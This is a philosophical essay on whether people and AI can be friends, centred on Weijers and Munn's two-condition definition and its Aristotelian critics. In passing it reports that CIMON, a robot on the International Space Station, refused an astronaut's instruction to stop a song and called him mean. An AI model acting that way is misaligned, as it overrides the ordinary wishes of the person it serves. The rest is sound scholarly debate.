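# Weijers and Munn's argument that friendship with AI does not require feelings

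## Aristotle and the case against robot friends up to early 2021

Dan Weijers and Nick Munn, philosophers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, argue that a person and an artificial intelligence can be genuine friends even if the AI feels nothing. In their 2022 book chapter *Human-AI Friendship*, they require only that each party wants good things for the other and that, for each of them, the rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the rest. They hold that some users of chatbots such as Replika already have an AI friend by this definition.

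Most of the philosophers Weijers and Munn argue against take their idea of friendship from Aristotle, as do some on their own side.

### Three kinds of friendship

In Books VIII and IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides friendships into three kinds according to what holds them together. A friendship of utility rests on mutual advantage. Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson, who have written on both Aristotle and AI, give the example of a piano teacher, Ana, who gives Dr Mona free lessons in return for letting Ana's family jump the queue at the emergency room. A friendship of pleasure rests on enjoyment, as between two people who meet every week for tennis. A friendship of virtue rests on each friend's good character. Aristotle thought this kind very rare, because it requires two virtuous people who want to become better through each other's company, and it takes a long time to develop.

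Many later writers reserve the word "genuine" for virtue friendship. Their reason, which Weijers and Munn take from a survey of the field by the philosopher Bennett Helm, is that friends of utility or pleasure care for each other as a means to something else, while virtue friends care for each other for their own sake. If Ana stops calling Dr Mona after the doctor retires, for example, Ana valued the queue-jumping. Aristotle himself still calls the lesser kinds friendship, and some of his readers draw the line less sharply. John Cooper, writing in 1977, took perfect friendship to be a model case, so that a more ordinary friendship can fall short of it and still contain real goodwill.

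The dispute is about whether a machine can be a virtue friend, since hardly anyone denies that one can be useful or fun. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, collects nine conditions for virtue friendship from the literature: reciprocity (which includes mutual goodwill), empathy, help towards self-knowledge, a shared life, special duties to one another, affection and well-wishing, love and admiration for the other's virtues, honesty, and basic social equality. If all nine are necessary, an objector needs to show only that a machine fails one of them.

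### What the objectors find missing

Maartje de Graaf, a communication scientist, argues in *An Ethical Evaluation of Human–Robot Relationships* (2016) that robots cannot be Aristotelian friends because they "genuinely lack mutuality and reciprocity", whatever their users perceive. She cites studies in which people came to feel that a robot returned their regard, and others in which people seemed to flourish in a robot's company. But as she reads Aristotle, perfect friendship also requires that each friend want the other's good and that the two be moral equals. She considers it unsettled whether robots could ever be our moral equals, and suggests that "companionship" is the better word for what people have with them, since companionship requires only a desire for company.

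She doesn't limit that conclusion to a particular time, but her support for it is narrower. She writes that existing robots are not sentient and have no feelings. For the lack of reciprocity, she cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and doesn't argue that a robot must lack it. Her objection therefore rules out friendship with the robots of 2016, but not necessarily with later ones.

In a blog post, the philosopher Alexis Elder (2016) considers robot friendship from the perspective of the person who has the robot. She offers a choice between two lives, which you will forget having made. In the first, named after the film *The Truman Show*, your friends are actors who never exploit or betray you, but do not care for you or enjoy your company. In the second, your friends are what they seem to be. Elder guesses that most of us would choose the second life, although the two look the same from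 the inside, and infers that the best lives involve reciprocal caring, "something today's robots can't pull off". She was concerned about nursing homes that used Paro, a robotic seal, to relieve loneliness, often among patients who could easily mistake a convincing imitation of a friend for a real one. Aristotle thought that counterfeiting friendship was worse than counterfeiting coins, and Elder fears that we may come to counterfeit friendship.

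One reader of the post complained that the choice was rigged. If the two lives are the same except that one includes a possible bonus, refusing the bonus would be irrational, so taking it doesn't show what the bonus is worth. Elder replied that we also mind a great deal about our friends' motives, and that the simplest explanation of all these reactions is that we care whether people care about us. That is a good answer to the complaint, but the actors lack two things, since they neither want your good for your sake nor feel anything for you. Preferring the genuine life doesn't show which of the two we would miss, and Weijers and Munn's whole case depends on distinguishing them.

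Elder returned to the subject in a 2017 post. Sociable robots, she wrote in a passage that Weijers and Munn quote, "offer mere friendship-experience without the distinctive value of genuine friends". She thought that friendships two people conduct entirely online do have that value. She also granted that Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, could be a real friend, because he is capable of valuing someone in the right way. In the comments under the post, she was inclined to say the same of Rachael, the android in *Blade Runner* who does not know that she is one, because Rachael has experiences, motives and a point of view. Elder's objection is therefore explicitly to present machines, which she excludes because they are "sufficiently simple and deterministic". That is a fair description of a robotic seal, but applying it to a large language model would need fresh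 argument.

In a paper that appeared online in 2020, Fröding and Peterson focus less on whether AI could be a friend than on how it should behave. They begin with CIMON, a talking robot on the International Space Station that refused to stop playing a song when an astronaut told it to and then accused him of being mean. They propose that social AI should imitate enough aspects of friendship to count as an "as-if friend". For instance, it might tell a user who lies on social media that the lie is wrong and help the user practise doing better. The proposal is for the sake of humans, because they fear that people who get used to ordering artificial servants about may start to treat other people the same way.

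Fröding and Peterson do not count an as-if friend as a friend, though, and here they rely on Aristotle's highest kind of friendship. As Weijers and Munn report their view, the love between friends must rest on reciprocal feelings of admiration, which an AI can only mimic. On this view, users should not feel friendship for the machine either, since it cannot return the feeling. In Weijers and Munn's summary, the obstacle sounds permanent, but Fröding and Peterson's own claim is narrower. They say that reciprocity is out of reach for current and near-future systems, and they mention in passing a future AI that would be capable of proper friendship.

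So none of the three objections shows that an AI could never be a friend. In *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) likewise argues only that current robots fail to meet conditions of mutual love and mutual recognition.

### Judging by behaviour

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that robots can pass Aristotle's test for friendship. He first argued this in a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and then at full length in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). Under his four conditions, friends must share values and interests (mutuality), present themselves as they really are (authenticity), stand on an equal footing (equality), and deal with each other in many settings (diversity).

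He relaxes the last two conditions, equality and diversity, for everybody. Human friends differ in their abilities and often meet only in a few familiar places, so perfect equality and perfect diversity cannot be necessary. Robots are better than we are at some things and worse at others, which arguably makes them our imperfect equals already.

Mutuality and authenticity are harder, because they seem to call for an inner life. Danaher answers that nobody can look into a human friend's mind to check that the shared values are really there. We go by what the friend says and does, and by whether it stays consistent over the years. If that is enough to make a human being a virtue friend, he argues, it is enough for a robot that behaves just as well. In the 2017 essay he admitted that no robot yet did, because their performances "just aren't good enough". Even if the whole argument fails, he adds,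 robots can still be friends of utility or pleasure, and those friendships have value too.

Danaher's argument treats the evidence that someone is a friend as if it were what makes someone a friend. Elder's actors supply all the evidence anyone could ask for, yet few people would call them friends. Danaher can reply that a person living among such actors would have no grounds for complaint, since everything the person could observe would confirm the friendship. That is true, but it shows only that the person would be justified in believing the actors were friends, and that belief could still be false.

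Ryland agrees with Danaher that people can be friends with robots, but she finds his conditions too easy to meet. An iPhone is better than its owner at some things and worse at others, and goes everywhere with them, so it appears to satisfy imperfect equality and imperfect diversity. Alexa, the voice assistant on her phone, will talk about dinosaurs for as long as she likes without sounding bored, but this hardly shows that Alexa is interested in dinosaurs. Danaher could require a richer performance, in which the machine sometimes raises the subject itself. But very few existing robots would then qualify, and Ryland wants an account on which people can have robot friends now. She was writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, with isolated people in mind.

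So Ryland gives up the idea that all nine conditions are necessary. Mutual goodwill is the threshold, and anything above it makes a friendship stronger. She compares three human cases. Bill, a friend from work, offers goodwill and shared activities. May, a pen pal, offers goodwill, empathy and a sense of equality. The friendship with Sam, an old friend, involves goodwill, empathy, shared activities, special duties and mutual acknowledgement. All three are genuine friends, and Sam is the closest. A social robot that shows goodwill and joins in a few activities ranks near the bottom of this scale but still counts as a friend. Ryland adds that such a friendship need not involve deception, because nobody has to pretend that the robot loves or empathises.

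Ryland's account depends on the claim that robots bear us goodwill, which she defends in a footnote. Social robots, she writes, are designed to interact with people and "consequently programmed to not harm humans". But something can be harmless without wishing anybody well. An iPhone is harmless too, and although Ryland would exclude it because it is not a social robot, the goodwill threshold alone gives no reason to. Weijers and Munn also face the question of what goodwill could amount to in a machine, since the first of their two conditions is wanting good things for the other.

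Coggins (2025), in *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, replies to the strategy of arguing from outward behaviour, which Coggins attributes to Danaher, Coeckelbergh and de Graaf. (De Graaf is an odd fit, because she says that all human social relationships rely on performance but denies that robots are Aristotelian friends.) The strategy borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared everyday encounters to acting. A waiter, for example, smiles at customers whether or not he is glad to see them. If friends also put on an act, a robot that acts the part convincingly would seem to be no worse a friend.

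Coggins answers with Goffman's own work on "passing", in which people from a stigmatised group hide that they belong to it. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at the office may come to like and trust a colleague, and tell that colleague that he is gay. To do so, he has to stop performing, and he stops so that the colleague can know him. Coggins holds that every friendship begins with some disclosure like this, though usually with less at stake. Friends must be able to tell each other true things about their lives, and a robot has not lived a life, so any life story it tells is fiction.

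Coggins is right that we want some of what a friend tells us to be true, however well the rest is acted, and the argument from performance leaves this out. But Coggins's own argument depends on the premise that robots cannot experience anything. Coggins states this premise without a time limit and supports it with evidence about current technology, so it gives readers who think a future machine might have experiences to share, as Data would, no reason to rule that machine out as a friend.

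Coggins requires that a friend have experiences of some sort. The earlier objectors require something more specific, a feeling directed at the friend. Fröding and Peterson require admiration, Elder requires caring, and Weijers and Munn read the lack of reciprocity that de Graaf describes as a lack of feeling too. Helm, in a passage that Weijers and Munn quote, reports "widespread agreement" that friends must feel joy at each other's successes and disappointment at each other's failures. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, says that a "friend" who acts the part but "feels no attachment, is not a real friend". Weijers and Munn call this requirement the appropriate sentimentality criterion. Fröding and Peterson take it so much for granted that they list sincere well-wishing among the things an AI can at best imitate, although well-wishing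 seems to be a matter of what one wants for another person and need not be a feeling.

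## The 2021–2022 argument that friends need not feel anything

Weijers and Munn first argued against this criterion at a conference in Gothenburg in September 2021, and published the argument as a chapter the next year. The objection they want to defeat has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Friends must feel love, care or other fitting emotions towards each other.
2. An AI cannot feel any of these things.
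3. So an AI cannot be anyone's friend.

The first premise is the appropriate sentimentality criterion. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must deny at least one of them.

In its weak version, the second premise is that today's AI cannot have these feelings. The strong version is that no AI ever will, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to be glad about someone's success or sad about their bad luck. De Graaf, Elder, and Fröding and Peterson gave reasons only for something like the weak version. But Weijers and Munn expect many readers to accept the strong one, because they doubt that digital minds are possible or can't see how anyone would find out whether a machine had feelings.

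Disputing the second premise would require settling those questions or waiting for better machines. Weijers and Munn instead deny the first premise, that friendship requires the feelings. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether an AI will ever have them, and the objection fails in both versions. An AI might still lack something else that friendship requires, so this alone would not make any AI a friend. Their two conditions are meant to specify what friendship does require.

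Weijers and Munn changed their minds about whether Danaher had already denied their first premise, that friendship requires feelings. In the talk, they say he denies it "on epistemic grounds (only displays matter)". In the chapter, they say he denies the strong version of the second premise, citing R2-D2 and the other *Star Wars* droids, who seem to have friendly feelings. Danaher's argument that we can only go by behaviour can be read both ways. It could mean that friendship consists only of behaviour, which would make feelings unnecessary and the first premise false. Or it could mean that behaviour is our only evidence of feelings, in which case friendship may still require them, and a robot that behaves well enough gives us as much reason to believe in its feelings as a person does. Maria Klingsheim, in her essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reads him the first way. Prvulovich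 (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, reads him more in the second way, and replies that we have other evidence, because we know from our own case that humans have feelings and we know roughly how language models work. The phrase "epistemic grounds" also fits the second reading better, so the chapter's version is probably an improvement.

Weijers and Munn also changed what they concede. In the talk, they assumed for the sake of argument that AI cannot have the feelings. In the chapter, they agree with Danaher that it plausibly will one day, but their argument does not depend on either claim.

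### How strongly friends feel

The chapter starts from the point that both sides accept: friendship rests on mutual caring. They disagree about whether caring has to include feeling, and Weijers and Munn first consider how much feeling it would require.

Shelly and Sam both wish their friend Charlie well and are glad when Charlie succeeds. Shelly is much gladder, but only because Shelly is an emotional person. Sam may want Charlie's success more and still feel less about it, perhaps because of depression or stress. When Charlie loses a loved one, Shelly is too distraught to help and may need as much support as Charlie does, while Sam turns up and does what a friend should. Munn and Weijers (2023), in *Can we be friends with AI?*, tell a similar story about a stoic friend and an emotional one. They add a friend who calmly plans how to help you reach a goal and does better than one who has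 great enthusiasm but no plan.

These cases show that more feeling doesn't always make a better friend, but they don't show that friends need not feel anything. Sam is glad about Charlie's success, if only a little. That is enough to meet the criterion, which sets no minimum strength for the feeling.

Shelly's failure to help also doesn't count against the usual view of friendship. When Weijers and Munn quote Helm on the "widespread agreement" that friends must feel joy and disappointment for each other, they leave out words from the middle of the passage. Helm writes in his survey, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship*, that people agree that caring about someone "involves both sympathy and action on the friend's behalf". The 2023 paper quotes the passage in full. Someone who holds that view can say that Shelly has the sympathy but falls short on the action on this occasion.

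Weijers and Munn could take the example of Sam further. Suppose Sam's depression gets worse, and for a month Sam feels no joy about anything but still wants things to go well for Charlie and still brings round dinner. Few people would say the friendship had lapsed for that month. The criterion has to account for this case, in which Sam temporarily has no feeling at all.

The next example is music. A moving soundtrack can make the difference between feeling very little and crying over fictional characters, but how good a friend you are surely doesn't depend on whether music is playing while you think about your friend. In the talk, Weijers and Munn had the audience consider how much they valued a good friend and whether strong feelings came with it, with a note to add music and then swap the friend for a stranger. Presumably, thinking about a stranger with music playing would sometimes evoke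 stronger feelings than thinking about a friend without it.

A surge of emotion is a bad measure of friendship, but so is a surge in wanting good things for someone, which Weijers and Munn want to keep as part of friendship. A well-made charity appeal can make you want good things for a stranger, for ten minutes, more urgently than you usually want them for your friends. Nobody would conclude that wanting good things for people has nothing to do with friendship. Music and film can stir up both feelings and desires for the wrong people, so we shouldn't judge a feeling or a desire by its strength at a single moment.

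### Feeling as a proxy

If friendship doesn't require feelings, Weijers and Munn need to explain why feelings seem so important. They argue that caring feelings often produce caring intentions, which in turn produce caring behaviour. If we value the feelings because of the behaviour, then the behaviour matters more, and the feelings are a proxy for it. They are not a very reliable proxy, since a warm-hearted friend may still never turn up. In 2023 Munn and Weijers added that feelings tend to move humans to act as friends, but that in an AI a caring attitude without the feelings would be enough.

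The argument depends heavily on whether we value a friend's feelings only as a proxy. We might value them both for what they lead to and for themselves. To test this, suppose two friends have an equally strong desire for you to recover from an illness, and help you equally. When you recover, one is overjoyed, and the other notes that what they wanted has happened. If feelings were only a proxy, you would have no reason to care which friend you had, but most people probably would care.

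Weijers and Munn anticipate some of this, allowing that we might be dismayed to learn that a friend had no strong feelings when thinking about us. They attribute the dismay to habit, because human friends usually have such feelings and so we expect them. But that would explain surprise better than dismay, since finding out that a friend had nine toes would surprise us without hurting us.

It is also unclear why Weijers and Munn require friends to wish each other well but don't require them to feel anything. Klingsheim's essay describes Ala, who says and does what a friend would for Pia, but only because she has high social status and being close to her secures his own. Ala is a poor friend at best, even if he keeps up the act for life and Pia never loses anything by it. Given their requirement, Weijers and Munn should agree, so they already accept that a friend's mental states can matter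 apart from their effects. If that is true of wanting, they need to explain why it isn't true of feeling, but in the chapter they say only that they "don't see a good reason for the feelings mattering".

Harry Frankfurt offers Weijers and Munn a better argument. Nimtz (2000) reports in *Love's Labours Lost?* that Frankfurt came to think caring is at heart a condition of the will, and that the usual feelings merely accompany it. If he is right, a friend who wants the best for you but feels nothing still fully cares about you. David Velleman holds nearly the opposite view. According to The Philosophical Salon, he thinks love is an emotional response to a person that is as involuntary as seeing and may not require us to do anything differently. The majority in Helm's survey require both sympathy and action. The proxy argument can't show which of these views is right, because anyone who accepts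 it has already sided with Frankfurt.

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, suggest why feelings might matter in friendship. They write that friends delight in each other's joy and suffer at each other's pain, and that in this way what is good for one becomes good for the other. A friend who is never glad or sorry about how your life goes would then have less of a share in it. Weijers and Munn could answer that someone who badly wants you to recover also has a stake in your recovery, because it gives them what they wanted. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether getting what you want does you any good if you feel nothing when you get it, which philosophers dispute.

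Prvulovich objects to the proxy argument for a different reason, which is that a nurse or a teacher can be caring in intention and behaviour without being your friend, even if you wish them well in return and your time together is rewarding. But many nurses feel real warmth for their patients and still aren't their friends, so the missing element can't be feeling. Prvulovich suggests that we want a friend to have singled us out and given us a special place in their world. An unfeeling friend could do that by putting our interests ahead of other people's. The nurse example is therefore a problem for the definition that Weijers and Munn go on to propose, but not for their claim that friends can do without feelings.

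### Depersonalisation disorder

People with depersonalisation disorder, about 1 per cent of the population, feel persistently detached from themselves, their surroundings and often their own emotions. Weijers and Munn write that the disorder often leaves people unable to feel love. If friendship requires such feelings, these people cannot be friends with anyone. Weijers and Munn think that the patients would probably reject that conclusion, and that the rest of us should too.

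Weijers and Munn's best argument is about real people whose illness may leave them feeling very little for anyone, whereas Shelly and Sam both feel something for Charlie. It would be cruel to tell these people that their friendships ended when they fell ill, and the claim would be hard to believe.

But the former patient they quote, from a BBC report, also gives critics some support. The patient said that relationships you know you value deeply "lose their essential quality", and that you know only "academically" that you love your family. A critic can take the first remark literally and argue that the feeling was essential, so the relationship is no longer what it was without it. Weijers and Munn can reply that the patient still speaks of valuing these relationships and loving these people, and is describing how things seemed from the inside.

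Weijers and Munn are right that this case is poor evidence that a friendship ends when the feeling goes. But it is rather good evidence that losing the feeling is a loss in itself, because the patient knew who mattered and still missed the feeling. The case therefore supports their rejection of feeling as a criterion for friendship, but counts against their conclusion that friendly feelings are valuable only so far as they predict or cause caring attitudes and behaviour.

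It is also uncertain how well wanting survives without feeling. In 2023 Munn and Weijers went further than in the chapter and called sentiment "not possible" for people with the disorder, but said that these people still understand the value of their friendships and act to maintain them. But an interviewee in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, who cannot feel love for their partner, says the condition "wrecks my motivation for everything" because "nothing feels real enough to warrant caring about". Someone like that may have lost some of the wanting along with the feeling, and so would not be a clear case of wanting without feeling. However, this is only one person, who still has a partner and knows, at least in theory, that things ought to matter.

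Defenders of the criterion can accept that these patients have friends. The criterion can't plausibly require constant feeling, since friends sleep and go for days without thinking of each other. Several philosophers already think of love as a disposition to feel joy, worry and so on when the occasion arises. A disposition can exist while something keeps it from showing, just as a wine glass in a padded box is still fragile. Perhaps people with depersonalisation disorder are still disposed to love their friends, and the illness gets in the way. The same would apply to Sam's bad month.

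Some laboratory evidence fits this idea. Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, played short recordings of emotional and neutral sounds to 22 people with the disorder and 15 other patients with similar levels of depression and anxiety. They expected the people with the disorder to have weaker bodily reactions. This group rated the emotional sounds as more neutral than the other patients did, but their skin, which sweats slightly when a person is aroused, reacted more strongly. Medford, Sierra and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self*, found that 14 patients with the disorder had weaker skin and brain reactions to unpleasant pictures than 25 healthy people did. Ten of the patients had a second scan after drug treatment. Symptoms had eased in five of them, and improvement was associated with more activity in the insula, a part of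 the brain involved in producing feelings.

The studies found conflicting results about the body's reactions, perhaps partly because they used different comparison groups. Neither measured how anyone felt about a friend. But both teams discuss the possibility that one part of the brain is suppressing emotional responses that would otherwise occur, which would fit a blocked disposition. If so, the patients meet the criterion after all, while a chatbot that has never had any tendency to feel does not.

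Weijers and Munn don't discuss dispositions, but they have a good reply available. The patients in the study by Medford and colleagues had been ill for 15 years on average, and one for more than 40. Someone who has felt nothing for their friends in all that time, but would if cured, has not shared in anyone's joy. If we still count them as a friend, it is probably because they have gone on wishing their friends well and acting on it, rather than because of the blocked disposition. It seems their friendships would not end even if a doctor found that the damage was permanent and the tendency to feel had gone for good.

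The critic can weaken the objection again and say that these friendships last because of the love the patient used to feel. On that view, friends must have felt something at some point. To test it, we need an example of a friend who has never felt anything.

### Spock, Spot and Hamish

Weijers and Munn's example of a friend without feelings is Spock from *Star Trek*. He is a Vulcan, and they describe Vulcans as highly rational and unemotional. Yet in the episode *Amok Time* he asks a human to stand by him at his wedding, where by tradition a groom brings his closest friends. Spock is a poor example, however, because Vulcans in the series mostly have strong emotions that they have learned to control, and he is half human. In the same episode, he believes he has killed Captain Kirk and breaks into a grin when Kirk turns out to be alive. Viewers who think of Spock as a real friend may be thinking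 of moments like this.

Their other alien, Spot, is invented for the argument and is a better example. Spot has beliefs and desires but none of the feelings that go with friendship. You and Spot have had many good times together, want the best for each other and have made sacrifices for each other. You ask Spot to stand by you at an important ceremony. Hamish, a human friend, objects that Spot can't, because a being without the right feelings is not a real friend. You then remember all the times when Hamish, who has the right feelings, failed to support you and Spot helped. Weijers and Munn would still have Spot stand by you, and would reject the requirement that a friend have the right feelings.

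Comparing Spot with Hamish makes the case too easy, because Hamish has been a bad friend. If caring takes both sympathy and action, Hamish falls short on action and Spot on sympathy. Spot can be better than Hamish without being a friend, just as a reliable taxi driver doesn't become your friend because your brother keeps forgetting to pick you up. A fairer comparison would be with a guest who has helped you as often as Spot has and is also happy for you. Many people would feel closer to that guest, which again suggests that feelings are worth something in themselves.

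Still, Spot can be a lesser friend than this guest and yet be a friend. Considered without Hamish, Spot is someone who has wanted good things for you for years, has given things up for you, and would do so again. Turning Spot away from the ceremony because of a missing emotion seems wrong, and here the critic can't appeal to a blocked disposition or to love that Spot once felt. A critic can insist that Spot is only a loyal ally, but that conclusion counts heavily against the criterion, and it's hard to see what would justify it except the criterion itself.

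Spot may not be as unfeeling as a chatbot, however. Weijers and Munn remove only the feelings we associate with friendship, so Spot could still feel boredom, curiosity or pain. People with depersonalisation disorder are also conscious, and their condition distresses them. So a critic could stop requiring that a friend feel love or joy, and require only that a friend be able to feel something. *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* considers a similar objection, that affection must be between two beings that feel. It answers that affection can simply mean valuing someone individually and not as a means to something else, and that we can value a partner this way whether or not it feels. This explains how a person could be fond of a chatbot, but the critic doubts whether a chatbot that feels nothing could be fond of a person.

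Weijers and Munn could take away the rest of Spot's feelings and ask us again about the ceremony. Spot would still turn up and help, but would experience nothing. It is much harder to say whether this Spot is a friend, partly because it is no longer obvious that Spot wants anything.

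## The two-condition definition compared with Aristotle's

The original Spot is a friend by the definition that Weijers and Munn go on to propose. They call it an inclusive account of friendship, and it has two conditions:

1. Mutual positive intentions: each party wants good things for the other and thinks that bringing them about is worthwhile.
2. A preponderance of rewarding interactions: for each party, the rewarding interactions clearly outweigh the rest.

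Weijers and Munn hold that each condition is necessary for friendship and that together they are sufficient, so a relationship that meets both is a friendship whatever else it lacks.

On this definition, friendship also comes in degrees. Once a relationship meets both conditions, the friendship is stronger the more the two want good things for each other and the more rewarding interactions they accumulate. In their 2021 talk, Weijers and Munn concluded that your best friend is the friend with whom you have the most "net positive interactions". Both length and intensity count, so a long hike together might add as much as an epiphany over coffee. This isn't a very plausible account of best friends. A colleague you have had a pleasant lunch with every working day for ten years may well have a higher total than your oldest friend, who lives abroad and whom you see for one week each summer. Yet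 few people would call the colleague their best friend. The account in the chapter is more plausible because it also counts how strongly the two wish each other well, but Weijers and Munn don't explain how to weigh that against the rewards.

### The con artist and the dull colleagues

Weijers and Munn illustrate each condition with a relationship that fails it. A con artist spends months being good company to someone in order to cheat them. The victim enjoys their company and believes they are friends, but the relationship is "merely a one-sided illusion of a friendship" because the good intentions are not mutual. The con artist may even feel sorry for the victim, but Weijers and Munn say this changes nothing, since anyone who gives your welfare such a low priority does not have the right attitude towards you.

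That remark adds to the condition, because a con artist can want good things for the victim, such as good health or a pay rise, without being willing to put the victim's good before the con. So positive intentions must include giving the other person's good some weight against your own. Weijers and Munn don't say how much weight. You can still be friends with someone who applies for the job you wanted, but probably not with someone who forges a bad reference to stop you getting it. Any definition of friendship is likely to be vague here, so this is not a serious fault.

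The other example is a pair of colleagues, both humanists who wish everyone well. After several meetings spent discussing science fiction, they decide not to see each other outside work, because one prefers *Star Wars*, the other *Star Trek*, and neither enjoys the conversation. They have mutual positive intentions but remain acquaintances. In 2023 Munn and Weijers added that two such people could become friends if they began to enjoy each other's company.

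But suppose the humanists had enjoyed those meetings from the start. They would then meet both conditions, although neither cares more about the other than about anyone else. Prvulovich objects that this kind of goodwill is "far from the depth we might expect of friendship", and the example of the kind nurse raises the same problem. Weijers and Munn could say that both cases are friendships to a very small degree. But then most people who get on would also be friends to some degree, and little would be left of the distinction they want to draw between friends and acquaintances. It would be better to require that friends want each other's good more than they want a stranger's, which would exclude anyone who is equally kind to everybody.

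Prvulovich also objects that the account allows a friend to lie to you or coerce you for your own good. The account deliberately allows some lies. In a short 2021 paper on online friendship, *Good Friendships Improve Our Lives. But Can Virtual Friendships Be Good?*, Munn and Weijers compare a lie that protects a surprise party with the lie of a house-sitter who promises to be reliable while planning a wild party in your home. They conclude that the deception we fear from friends is malicious, and that requiring positive intentions deals with it. Someone who hides a job offer from you because they think the job would make you miserable is harder to classify. They wish you well, and you may go on enjoying their company because you never find out. The definition counts this person as a friend, which seems right to me only in the sense that a friend can wrong you badly.

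### Two meanings of "preponderance"

Weijers and Munn give different accounts of how rewarding a friendship has to be. In the 2022 chapter, friends need "a clear positive net balance of interactions", but in the 2023 paper they need "a clear majority of rewarding interactions". Unlike a majority, a net balance depends on how good or bad each interaction was, as well as how many were good.

Suppose two people who wish each other well meet ten times. Six meetings are mildly pleasant, worth +1 each to both of them, and four end in bitter arguments, worth −3 each. They are friends by the 2023 wording, if 60 per cent is a clear enough majority, but not by the 2022 wording, because the total is 6 − 12 = −6. The wordings can also disagree in the other direction. If three meetings are wonderful, worth +5 each, and seven are slightly tedious, worth −1 each, the total is +8 but only 30 per cent of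 the meetings were rewarding, so the two people are friends only by the 2022 wording.

The change was probably not deliberate. The online friendship paper had already used "clear majority" before the talk and the chapter used net balances. The chapter also says that rewarding interactions must outweigh the negative and neutral ones together. A neutral interaction adds nothing to a sum, so this requirement makes sense only if we are counting interactions.

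A net balance is the better choice, because counting interactions gives ten minutes of small talk the same importance as the night a friend sat with you in hospital, and Weijers and Munn think intensity matters. But the definition ignores when the interactions took place on either wording. Two people who were inseparable at school and haven't spoken for thirty years still have a positive balance and a clear majority of positive interactions, and they may still wish each other well. Lott and Hasselberger, who count a shared life as part of friendship, point out that friendships can fade when people stop doing things together.

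One cheerful conversation with a stranger on a train also gives a positive total and a majority of 100 per cent. Weijers and Munn suggest that fleeting experiences don't reach "the quantitative requirements of a preponderance", so they want a minimum amount of contact, but their definition doesn't include one.

### Virtue and equality

Weijers and Munn hold that all three of Aristotle's bases for friendship (use, pleasure and good character) can make an interaction rewarding. Some people want moral or intellectual growth from their friends, and others want fun or some other benefit. But the definition excludes some relationships based on use. If Ana, the piano teacher, cares only about jumping the queue and doesn't care how Dr Mona's life goes, the two lack the mutual positive intentions that the definition requires.

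Munn and Weijers have two main arguments for dropping the virtue standard. The first is that a child who calls another child a friend because they have fun together seems to be right, although neither has a fully formed character to admire. The second is that adults who are not especially honest or brave also have friends, and hardly anyone would have a friend if friendship required all the virtues.

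These are good arguments against philosophers who call only virtue friendship genuine. They are less effective against Aristotle, who uses children as an example of friends for pleasure and reserves only the primary, strict sense of the word "friendship" for good people. An Aristotelian can therefore agree that the children are friends and still object that Weijers and Munn define the looser sense when the dispute was about the strict one.

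Lott and Hasselberger make a version of this objection that doesn't depend on virtue. They distinguish the central case of friendship from derivative uses of the word, as in "Facebook friends". In the central case, two people care about each other for the other's own sake, both know and welcome this, and they share some of their lives. Children and dishonest adults can do all of that, so Munn and Weijers's examples don't count against this standard. The inclusive account doesn't require friends to know about each other's goodwill. Two strangers who enjoy playing chess online every week and wish each other well would be friends by this definition, even if neither knew that the other cared.

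"Of course, Aristotelians would disagree", Munn and Weijers wrote on a slide in 2023. Munn and Weijers can fairly reply that their definition fits how we use the word, since most people have friends who are teammates and neighbours as well as soulmates. But they also want friendship to matter, and they begin the chapter by noting that many theories of well-being count it among the few things that are good for us in themselves. Those theories may have been meant for the central case of friendship. A relationship that only just meets the two conditions doesn't become that valuable just because we call it friendship.

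*The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* keeps the virtue ideal, so Danaher is less open to the charge of changing the subject than Weijers and Munn, who replace that ideal with something easier to meet. If Danaher is right, a robot can be the best kind of friend, which is a stronger conclusion than theirs. But Weijers and Munn are stricter than he is in one way, because they don't accept consistent behaviour as enough for friendship. If the con artist died before stealing anything, they could still deny that the con artist was a friend, who never had good intentions.

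Aristotelians also require friends to be equals. Munn and Weijers answer that people with severe intellectual disabilities have real and mutually beneficial friendships with people without such disabilities. They challenge objectors to explain why inequality between a person and an AI would be different. They think dogs can be our friends too, and they expect AI to at least match us in knowledge and in understanding emotions.

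The example of disability shows that friends can differ enormously in ability. But it doesn't address de Graaf's worry that robots are not our moral equals, because people with intellectual disabilities are our moral equals. Greater knowledge wouldn't make an AI our moral equal. Dogs are a better example, at least for anyone who thinks a dog can be a friend without having the same moral standing as a person. Lott and Hasselberger also accept friendships with animals.

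### Captive friends

By 2025 the inequality objection had become partly about whether these friendships are good. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) reply to the claim that inequality keeps friendships with AI from being good. In *Captive friends*, a talk given in Wellington that December, Weijers (2025) discusses one such inequality: most AI companions can't leave their users, though their users can leave them.

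One objection is that friends must be free to leave. If so, a person and an AI could meet both conditions and still not be friends. Weijers, who now calls the account the "low-bar" definition, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's play *No Exit*, whose characters must share a room forever. He says that if people in that position had positive intentions towards each other and mostly found their time together rewarding, they would be friends even though they couldn't leave. He says the real worry is being stuck with someone abusive, and most abusive people don't have positive intentions, so they wouldn't meet the definition anyway.

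Weijers suspects that the objection confuses not being a friend with being a bad friend, meaning one who has bad effects. Someone who always talks you into another drink may be bad for you and still be your friend. Similarly, an AI companion's inability to leave could be harmful without preventing friendship. Users who can abuse a companion without losing it may become worse people and treat others badly, and the abuse probably makes the relationship less rewarding. Weijers thinks the abuse can also be bad for the AI, even if the AI feels nothing, in roughly the way that a software upgrade can be good for it.

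Weijers therefore proposes that policy should require AI companions to be able to end a relationship, particularly if the user is abusive or turns out to be too young for the service. The companion should first try to fix the problem, and could give a warning, which should make a vulnerable user less likely to lose it over one bad remark. The user could start again with another companion, so the company would keep its customer. But an abusive user who can get a new companion right away may not learn much from losing the old one, unless the shared history mattered to them.

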